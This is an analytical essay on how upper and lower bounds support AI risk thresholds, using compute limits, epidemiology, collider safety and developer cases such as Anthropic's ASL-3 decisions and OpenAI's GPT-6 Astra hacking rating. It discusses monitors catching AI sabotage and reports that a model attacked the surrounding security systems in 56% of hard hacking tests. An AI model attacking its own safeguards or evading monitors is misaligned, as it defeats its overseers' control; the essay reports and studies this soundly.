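Several laws use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning toward the total.

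Computation appeals to legislators as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can often estimate it afterwards. A model above the threshold only gets a closer look, as with the EPA's screening values. But regulators can safely clear every model below the threshold only if no one can build a dangerous model with that little computation. They would need a lower bound on the computation a dangerous model requires. Cotra and Epoch offered upper bounds for a different kind of AI, so their work can't provide that lower bound.

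Better algorithms steadily undermine any fixed threshold. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. If a level of performance took *C*₀ operations at the start, then after *t* months it takes

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

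The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Twenty-eight months later, a developer could match a model from that time trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Across the interval, the reduction ranges from a factor of 4 to nearly 50.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is an early example. Its published size and training data imply that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. The original GPT-4 probably used about 2 × 10²⁵, six times as much. On METR's old suite, DeepSeek-V3 had a time horizon of about 18 minutes, compared with about five minutes for GPT-4.

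A count of training operations also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. AISI capped its hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do. In its larger simulated attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably still improve beyond that. Using more tokens doesn't change a model's training total, so an attacker can get better performance from a model without bringing it closer to the legal threshold.

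Legislators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but to keep pace with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, they would have to halve it every eight months. Each cut would bring more ordinary models under the rules. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold and to designate individual models below it, using other evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

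## How bounds combine and how they stop being conservative

Few safety arguments use only one bound. DeepMind's scheming case used two, and Anthropic's August report multiplied three factors. Even a single bound has to hold across three links before we can infer anything about harm from it. The combined result can be wrong, or too loose to use, when every bound in the argument is correct.

### Which bound each input needs

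As with a single quantity, upper bounds on several inputs cap the risk *R* only if *R* never falls when one of them rises. If *R* falls as an input rises, capping *R* requires a lower bound on that input instead.

For example, suppose an AI agent attempts sabotage *a* times a year and a monitor catches a share *s* of the attempts. The number that get through is

$$R = a(1-s) \le U_a\,(1-L_s)$$

where *U*ₐ is an upper bound on attempts and *L*ₛ is a lower bound on the share caught. With at most 50 attempts and a monitor that catches at least 80%, at most ten get through. A tester who used upper bounds throughout, and put in 95% as the most the monitor could catch, would get 2.5, which the true number could easily exceed.

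Some inputs can both raise and lower the risk. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, and the model's skill *q* is both the chance that an attack would work and the chance that the monitor catches it. The risk is then *q*(1 − *q*). If *q* is between 40% and 80%, the risk is 24% at the lower end and 16% at the upper end, but it peaks at 25% when *q* is 50%, so neither end gives a valid upper bound. The tester could instead treat attack and monitoring skill as separate inputs and assume the worst for each, which gives 80% × 60%, or 48%. This bound is valid but nearly twice as high as necessary, because it assumes that the same model has a skill of 80% when attacking and 40% when monitoring.

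### Errors that were supposed to go one way

Epidemiologists have long dealt with an error that many of them believed was one-sided. Suppose researchers want to know how much a chemical raises the risk of a disease, but they misclassify some people at random as exposed or unexposed. The disease rates in the two groups then look more alike than they are, so the chemical looks less harmful. If this always happened, the measured effect would be a lower bound on the true one.

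van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, trace the idea to a formula that Spearman derived more than a century ago for the correlation between two variables. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, report from a review of 565 medical papers that the belief was still common and that authors almost never backed it up with analysis.

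Even where the rule applies, it describes the average of many studies. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated studies of 10,000 people in which exposure multiplied a 1% risk by 1.5 and researchers misclassified a fifth of each group. The average estimate was 1.28, below the true 1.5, as the rule predicts. But by chance, 19% of the studies gave an estimate above 1.5, so their results would have failed as lower bounds.

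Error in a different variable can push even the average estimate the wrong way. In Brakenhoff and colleagues' data on 7,395 patients with diseased blood vessels, each extra 10 points of blood pressure went with an 11% higher rate of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. After adjustment for age, sex and a measure of blocked leg arteries, the figure fell to 3%. When the researchers added random error to the artery measure alone, blood pressure looked more harmful than it was, because adjusting for a noisy measure corrects for less of the patients' other disease.

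The same error can make a study underestimate or overestimate an effect, depending on its design, as *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains. Suppose a chemical raises the risk of a disease from 1% to 6%, an effect of five percentage points. In two towns of equal size, 20% and 60% of people are exposed, so 2% and 4% get the disease. Researchers again misclassify a fifth of the exposed people and a fifth of the unexposed. If they compare individuals, they find an effect of about 2.9 points. If they compare the towns, they measure exposure of 32% and 56%, so they attribute the two-point gap in disease to a 24-point gap in exposure instead of the true 40, and estimate an effect of 8.3 points.

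With three or more levels of exposure, random misclassification can turn a rising trend into a falling one, as Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) showed in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* still argues that random errors in measuring fluoride typically weaken the observed link, so the true one may be stronger. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't make the observed link a lower bound. Van Smeden and colleagues advise against claiming to know even the direction of the error without a quantitative analysis. Their advice also applies to AI testers who assume that a flawed test can only make a model look weaker, since cheating and leaked answers make it look stronger.

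### Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time

Suppose an attack does harm only if it gets past an input filter, an automated monitor and a human reviewer, and each of them misses at most 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss at most 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%). Without that assumption, the only guarantee is

$$P(\text{all fail}) \le \min(p_1, p_2, p_3) = 10\%$$

because all three might miss exactly the same attacks. This ceiling is a hundred times higher, although nothing about the individual safeguards has changed.

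| What the developer can show, besides the 10% limits | Upper bound on joint failure |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.1% |
| One attack in 100 beats all three, and failures on the rest are independent | About 1.1% |
| The monitor misses at most half of what passes the filter, and the reviewer at most 80% of what passes both | 4% |
| Nothing | 10% |

If one attack in 100 exploits a weakness that the filter and the monitor share, they are about ten times as likely to both fail as they would be if their failures were independent. Such weaknesses are plausible if, for instance, both use the same language model.

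If testers attacked all three safeguards together, the rule of three implies that they would need about 3,000 attacks with no successes to put joint failure below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that each safeguard misses less than 10% takes only 29 trials without a miss per safeguard, or 87 in total. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently therefore replaces about 2,900 trials, so the assumption needs careful justification.

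### Several bounds at 95% confidence

Confidence also leaks away when an argument needs several bounds to hold at once. If each of *k* bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{all are right}) \ge 1 - 0.05k$$

For ten bounds, this guarantees only 50%. If their errors are independent, the figure is 60%. For 20 bounds, it guarantees nothing.

Testers can fix this with a fairly modest increase in testing. To keep 95% confidence in ten bounds together, they can calculate each at 99.5%. For a test with no observed failures, that raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to 5.3/*n*, so they need about 77% more trials to get the same limit.

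If an argument needs only one of its bounds to hold, extra bounds help. Two 95% bounds are both wrong at most 5% of the time, and only 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent. But reporting only the lowest of several bounds makes an error more likely. If five teams each calculate a 95% upper bound and the developer quotes the smallest, the chance that it is too low can be as high as 25%. Arah (2026), in *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters*, warns epidemiologists against a related temptation to pick the narrowest bound on a possible bias when it saves the result and reject a wider one that would explain the result away.

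### The chance that the argument is wrong

So far the bounds have taken their own premises for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe *X* given that the argument *A* behind the calculation is sound. The overall probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

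Since no probability can exceed 1, it follows that

$$P(X) \le P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe below one in a billion, and its readers are 99% sure its premises hold. The guaranteed ceiling is then about 1%. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would leave the ceiling at about 1%, while raising confidence in the premises to 99.9% would lower it to about 0.1%.

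One per cent is a ceiling and may be far above the best estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total is just over one in a million, still a thousand times the report's figure. The second probability is usually harder to defend, because few people know how likely a catastrophe would be if their reasoning about it were wrong.

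The paper uses retractions to estimate how often arguments fail. Medical journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The retraction rate is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

Pessimistic inputs do not protect against flaws in the model itself. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Even with a high value for every quantity it included, the model would still have omitted that contribution.

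Ord and colleagues argue that if the calculated risk is one in a billion, practically any correction will raise it, though they agree that in general a hidden error can also mean the true risk is lower than calculated. They also apply the argument to their own paper. In their example, even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

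### The collider bounds

Physicists faced this problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. Two groups used the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature to calculate upper bounds on the risk. Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, and Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode. Dar's group put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below two in 100 million.

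Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that these figures were bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk might well be zero. But a bound can reassure the public on its own only if people would accept a risk *equal* to it. With six billion people alive, a risk of two in 100 million means 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks it clear that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious bound from Busza's group, about one in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths.

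The first version of that group's paper said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but the group withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Dar's group claimed that its bound made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, but a risk of two in 100 million per decade adds up to one expected catastrophe over those 50 million decades.

The Moon figures were also weaker than they looked. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that they assume a rate at which cosmic rays would have produced, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. The Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving at that rate, so its survival is only weak evidence against that rate. By the rule of three, a 95% bound would be three times as high.

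The strangelet argument from Dar's group needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They closed the gap and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held even though experts had relied on a flawed argument for it.

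A separate argument for the same conclusion helps because both have to fail before the conclusion loses its support. The safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three in sequence. For example, black holes should evaporate at once, but if they didn't, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million if the flaws are independent, but could be as high as 1% if they aren't. Kent raised this issue for strangelets. The bounds from the Moon and stars also relied on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could have undermined both.

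*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano, one of the black-hole report's two authors, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A probability that small can only be conditional on the physics being right.

### Weakening an assumption instead of dropping it

Replacing a bound's strong premises with weaker ones can make it too wide to be useful, as Manski's work on partial identification shows. Suppose a treatment has outcomes between 0 and 1. Before researchers see any data, its average effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Data without further assumptions cut that range in half, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the result often still includes zero, so researchers can't tell whether the treatment helps or harms. In 1953, the statistician Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers and gave them up as too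 conservative.

Manski and Pepper proposed a middle way, which *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes. Researchers often assume that two groups or periods are exactly alike and call this an approximation. Manski and Pepper instead assume that the two differ by at most a stated amount *δ*:

$$|p_{\text{use}} - p_{\text{test}}| \le \delta$$

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2% of test conversations. If real use is the same as the test, the rate in real use is also 2%. With no assumption about how the two are related, it could be anything up to 100%. If the two rates differ by at most three percentage points, the rate in real use is at most 5%. Someone still has to justify the three-point limit, but a reader who would allow ten points can see that the upper bound becomes 12%.

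Stating assumptions this way can also expose a mistake. Suppose the previous model had a harm rate of 9% in real use, and the developer assumes that the new model's rate is within two percentage points of that. The new rate must then be between 7% and 11%, which contradicts the 5% ceiling, so at least one of the assumptions is false. A tester who averaged the 2% and the 9% would get a plausible 5.5% and miss the conflict.

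Manski thinks researchers avoid such ranges because journals and the public reward definite answers, a temptation he calls "the lure of incredible certitude". In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski complains that economists then present as optimal whichever policy looks best under their exact estimates.

### When worst cases pile up

Combining upper bounds can also make an estimate too cautious. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors, and the 95% upper bound on each is ten times its median. Multiplying the three bounds gives 1,000 times the risk's median, but all three factors are unlikely to be that high together. If each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true 95% upper bound on the risk is only about 54 times its median. The product of the three bounds is about 18 times higher, and the risk would exceed it only once in roughly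 460 cases.

The rule for joint confidence guarantees only 85% confidence in the same figure. The stacked bound is therefore much too conservative if the factors are independent, but it may not be conservative enough if they aren't. Determining its safety margin requires studying how the factors vary together.

Nuclear regulators have used combinations of pessimistic assumptions for decades. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant, an emergency system has to keep the fuel from overheating. US rules required operators to calculate that system's performance using a list of such assumptions called Appendix K. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, from 1977, describes the result as a conservative upper bound on the temperature and oxidation of the tubes that hold the fuel. It adds that the calculation couldn't show what would happen in an accident, and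 that nobody had quantified how conservative it was.

In 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its reactor safety limits but approved a second way to show that a reactor meets them. The NRC explained in 2000 that operators can either follow Appendix K or analyse the accident realistically and estimate the uncertainty of that analysis. One common method is to run a simulation 59 times, with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and take the highest temperature. If 5% of all possible runs were hotter than some level, the chance that 59 runs would all miss them is 0.95⁵⁹, or less than 5%. The highest result is therefore, with 95% confidence, at least as hot as 95% of possible runs.

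The realistic method also produces an upper bound, but engineers allow for uncertainty once, in the final result, instead of adding pessimism to every input. The bound still depends on a sound simulation and correct input ranges.

The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British guide, calls over-conservatism "relatively common" and says it makes safety cases larger, more complex and more expensive to produce.

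### Choosing between estimates and bounds

Best estimates with stated uncertainty work better than bounds for comparing options, because they show how likely each outcome is and include all the errors in one calculation. Arah recommends bounds only as rough first calculations before a full probabilistic analysis.

But that analysis needs a probability for every unknown, including how the unknowns are related. Nuclear engineers can get many of these probabilities from experiments on cooling systems. AI developers have little data on how large elicitation gaps usually are, and none on how often models deceive them without being caught, so any 95% limit they calculated would be a judgemental bound. Manski argues for bounds because people who disagree about strong assumptions can often agree on weak ones, and can then decide what to do without first settling which theory is true.

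One rule for doing so is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. Suppose a precaution would remove a risk of losing $1 billion, and all anyone knows is that the risk is between 0% and 5%. If the developer buys the precaution and the risk was zero, its regret is the price. If it doesn't and the risk was 5%, its regret is the expected loss of $50 million minus the price. The rule therefore favours buying the precaution if it costs less than $25 million.

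If stacked worst cases had raised the upper bound to 50%, the same rule would justify spending up to $250 million, even if the true risk were tiny and the money could have prevented more harm elsewhere. A best estimate of 0.1% would justify only $1 million, so a developer who trusted it would turn down a $2 million precaution. If the true risk were 5%, the developer would be accepting an expected loss 25 times as large as the saving.

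## Bounds in developers' risk decisions

AI developers face the same choice between estimates and bounds when a model approaches a danger threshold in their own safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide what to do when they lack a reliable upper bound on the risks from biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research.

### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's biology ratings

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. As Anthropic described the policy in May 2025, the stronger safeguards applied if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. If *T* is the threshold and *m* is the safety margin implied by "sufficiently far", Anthropic could use the weaker safeguards only if it had an upper bound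 *U* such that

$$U < T - m$$

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 met this condition, but it could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4. It later explained that, because test scores had risen, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had also not shown that Opus 4 could provide such help.

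Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. These included limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would make it hard for a thief to copy a file as large as the weights unnoticed. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

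Anthropic also claimed an upper bound in the same announcement, saying it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. But outsiders can't check a claim that a model is below a level without knowing how that level is defined.

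OpenAI took a similar approach. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold in biology. In July it released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month later, OpenAI judged that it did have an upper bound for the gpt-oss models, and it published their weights.

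### Trials with novices

These thresholds concern how much a model helps a novice, which researchers can measure by giving some novices a model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

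The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial could not exclude a ratio of 1, or no effect. But to rule out a dangerous amount of help, a developer needs the top of the interval to be below the dangerous level. The top here was 2.62, so for people and models like these, the trial rules out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. Multiplying the internet group's success rate by 2.62 gives about 17%, or roughly one person in six instead of one in 15.

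Treating a non-significant result as proof of safety would also favor weak trials. A trial a quarter of the size with the same success rates would also have found no significant difference, but the upper end of its interval would have been roughly 10. Even the real trial was too small given how few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

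Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) This is the best single estimate from the trial, although the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks.

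Models made a much clearer difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On one virology test, average scores were 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. The bottom of the interval is well above 1, so the study shows that models help with these tasks. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because someone can answer questions about an experiment without the hands-on skill to do it. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

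Applying the figure of 2.62 to a real attacker requires several assumptions. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, so the absolute success rates are weak evidence of how someone starting from nothing would do. More skilful users might also have got more help from the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

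The upper bound also doesn't apply to later models. Suppose *q*ₒₗ𝒹 is the help an older model gives and *q*ₙₑ𝓌 is the help from a newer one that is at least as useful. A lower bound *L* on the older model's help carries over, because

$$q_{\text{new}} \ge q_{\text{old}} \ge L$$

An upper bound on *q*ₒₗ𝒹 puts no limit on *q*ₙₑ𝓌. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The trial is more useful for judging the May 2025 decision, because its participants could use Opus 4. It suggests that the model gave ordinary novices at most modest help with laboratory work, but Anthropic could not have known this when it released the model.

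### A survey in place of saturated tests

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields. The argument required an upper bound on the model's research ability, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

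METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, points out that the lowest answer available in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. So even if every respondent were a perfect forecaster and chose this answer, the survey could only show that the chance was below 50%, which is far from showing that it was "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

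Five of the 16 people surveyed gave a higher answer at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

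METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees. But Anthropic had followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. This can correct answers that are too high but not ones that are too low, so it biases the result downwards, which is the wrong direction for an upper bound. The survey's wording may have had the same effect. Its title referred to the safety level that the answers would help rule in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

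METR's most important objection would apply even to a perfect survey. AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers, for example by writing all the code and running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. An upper bound that rules out full automation does not rule out this acceleration, which could create the same dangers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months of use without any public report that it had automated an important field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The bound affected how much Anthropic had to prove, because the company had said its risk reports would have to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that the model lacked this ability.

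### A threshold at twice the speed

By August the threshold had changed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force from July, which had two conditions. Anthropic had to observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration also had to be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to other causes such as more computing power.

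Anthropic's August report concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, the company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The version METR read in private expressed more doubt. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

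Anthropic needed an upper bound below 2 to show that it was below the threshold. Its estimate was at best slightly below 2, and the company admitted that the true value might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

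The public conclusion allowed Anthropic to continue development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release its strongest internal model but was not broadly slowing development.

METR also assessed the acceleration itself, and judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) The threshold of 2 is inside the interval, so METR's result doesn't prove whether Anthropic had crossed it.

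Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, fearing that it could accelerate other developers. METR itself relied mainly on information from Anthropic for its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, summarised in METR (2026). That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days.

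In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on observations of current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast, not a lower bound on the present acceleration. A forecast is reasonable for an early warning, because a lower bound would not have passed 2 until the acceleration was almost certain.

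### The evidence that Astra is "Critical"

OpenAI used both kinds of bound when it rated GPT-6 Astra for hacking. Under its policy, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It had preliminary test results and expert opinions, and was still assessing the model. Even so, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

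OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. This is a claim that a lower bound has reached the threshold, so it needs successes as evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it can't have remembered from published reports. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer by having a well-protected browser open a file, and combined several flaws to gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

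Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in outside tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 39% of the Hard ones, and none of the Elite ones. Despite the failures, the handful of successful attacks prove what Astra can do to those targets. But the first part of OpenAI's definition refers to "many" systems, so someone has to judge whether the results extend to many others.

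The rating allowed OpenAI to release Astra with restrictions. Only a small group of testers would initially get its most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is an upper-bound claim and much harder to prove than the rating. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining safeguards would have to stop the other 8.5%, and real attackers may find methods that the tests did not include.

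### What the Zero Energy result adds

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published further evidence from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers reviewed its security and did not plant a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI considers these results support for the Critical rating.

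Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 attempts for the newer model. If the runs were independent, this gives a 95% lower limit of 78% on its success rate on this network under these conditions. But two of the conditions made the attack easier. No security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model more access at the start than the institute had intended. For an attack on a similar real network, the chance of success is roughly

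$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{route}) \times P(\text{not stopped})$$

*P*(access) is the chance of getting the same starting access, *P*(route) is the chance of then finding a way through the network, and *P*(not stopped) is the chance that defenders don't stop the attack. The institute's test puts a lower limit of 78% on the second factor only. If attackers could get the access half the time and defenders stopped 80% of attacks, the lower limit on success would be about 8% (0.5 × 0.78 × 0.2). Without lower limits on the other two factors, the only guaranteed lower limit on the whole attack's chance of success is zero.

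An 8% chance could still be alarming, because attempts are cheap. AISI put the newer model's median cost at $168 per run, so one success would cost about $2,200 on average if each attempt had the same chance. Against a real company, later attempts would probably be harder, because defenders who noticed the first could close the route.

Because there were no defenders, the result is weaker evidence about real attacks, but it is not evidence of safety. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result describes what someone could do after stealing the weights or completely bypassing the safeguards. An ordinary user of the public version would face the safeguards.

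The result also reduced the institute's chances of finding an upper bound. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier network, The Last Ones, but UK AISI recorded only three successes in ten attempts. The institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*), but the newest models have saturated it.

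### "No evidence" and "ruled out"

Companies have used similar-sounding phrases for quite different kinds of evidence.

| Company's wording | Subject | Evidence behind it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "could no longer confidently rule out" | Opus 4, weapons | No sufficient upper bound | Release with ASL-3 protections |
| "ruled out" | Opus 4's need for ASL-4 | A claimed upper bound | No ASL-4 protections |
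| "None of the participants believed" | Opus 4.6, research | Staff judgement used as an upper bound | Risk rated very low |
| "not yet by a factor of 2" | Acceleration in August 2026 | An estimate used as an upper bound | Threshold treated as not met |
| "cannot rule out" | Astra, hacking, August | No sufficient upper bound | Work paused until security improved |
| "meets" | Astra, hacking, September | A lower bound from successful attacks | Restricted release |
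| "made no such attempts in these tests" | Astra, unauthorised attacks | A test with no observed failures | Cited as evidence of better alignment |

*Path to Astra* describes tests in which OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI carefully limits its claim to "these tests" and notes that the figures do not describe normal use.

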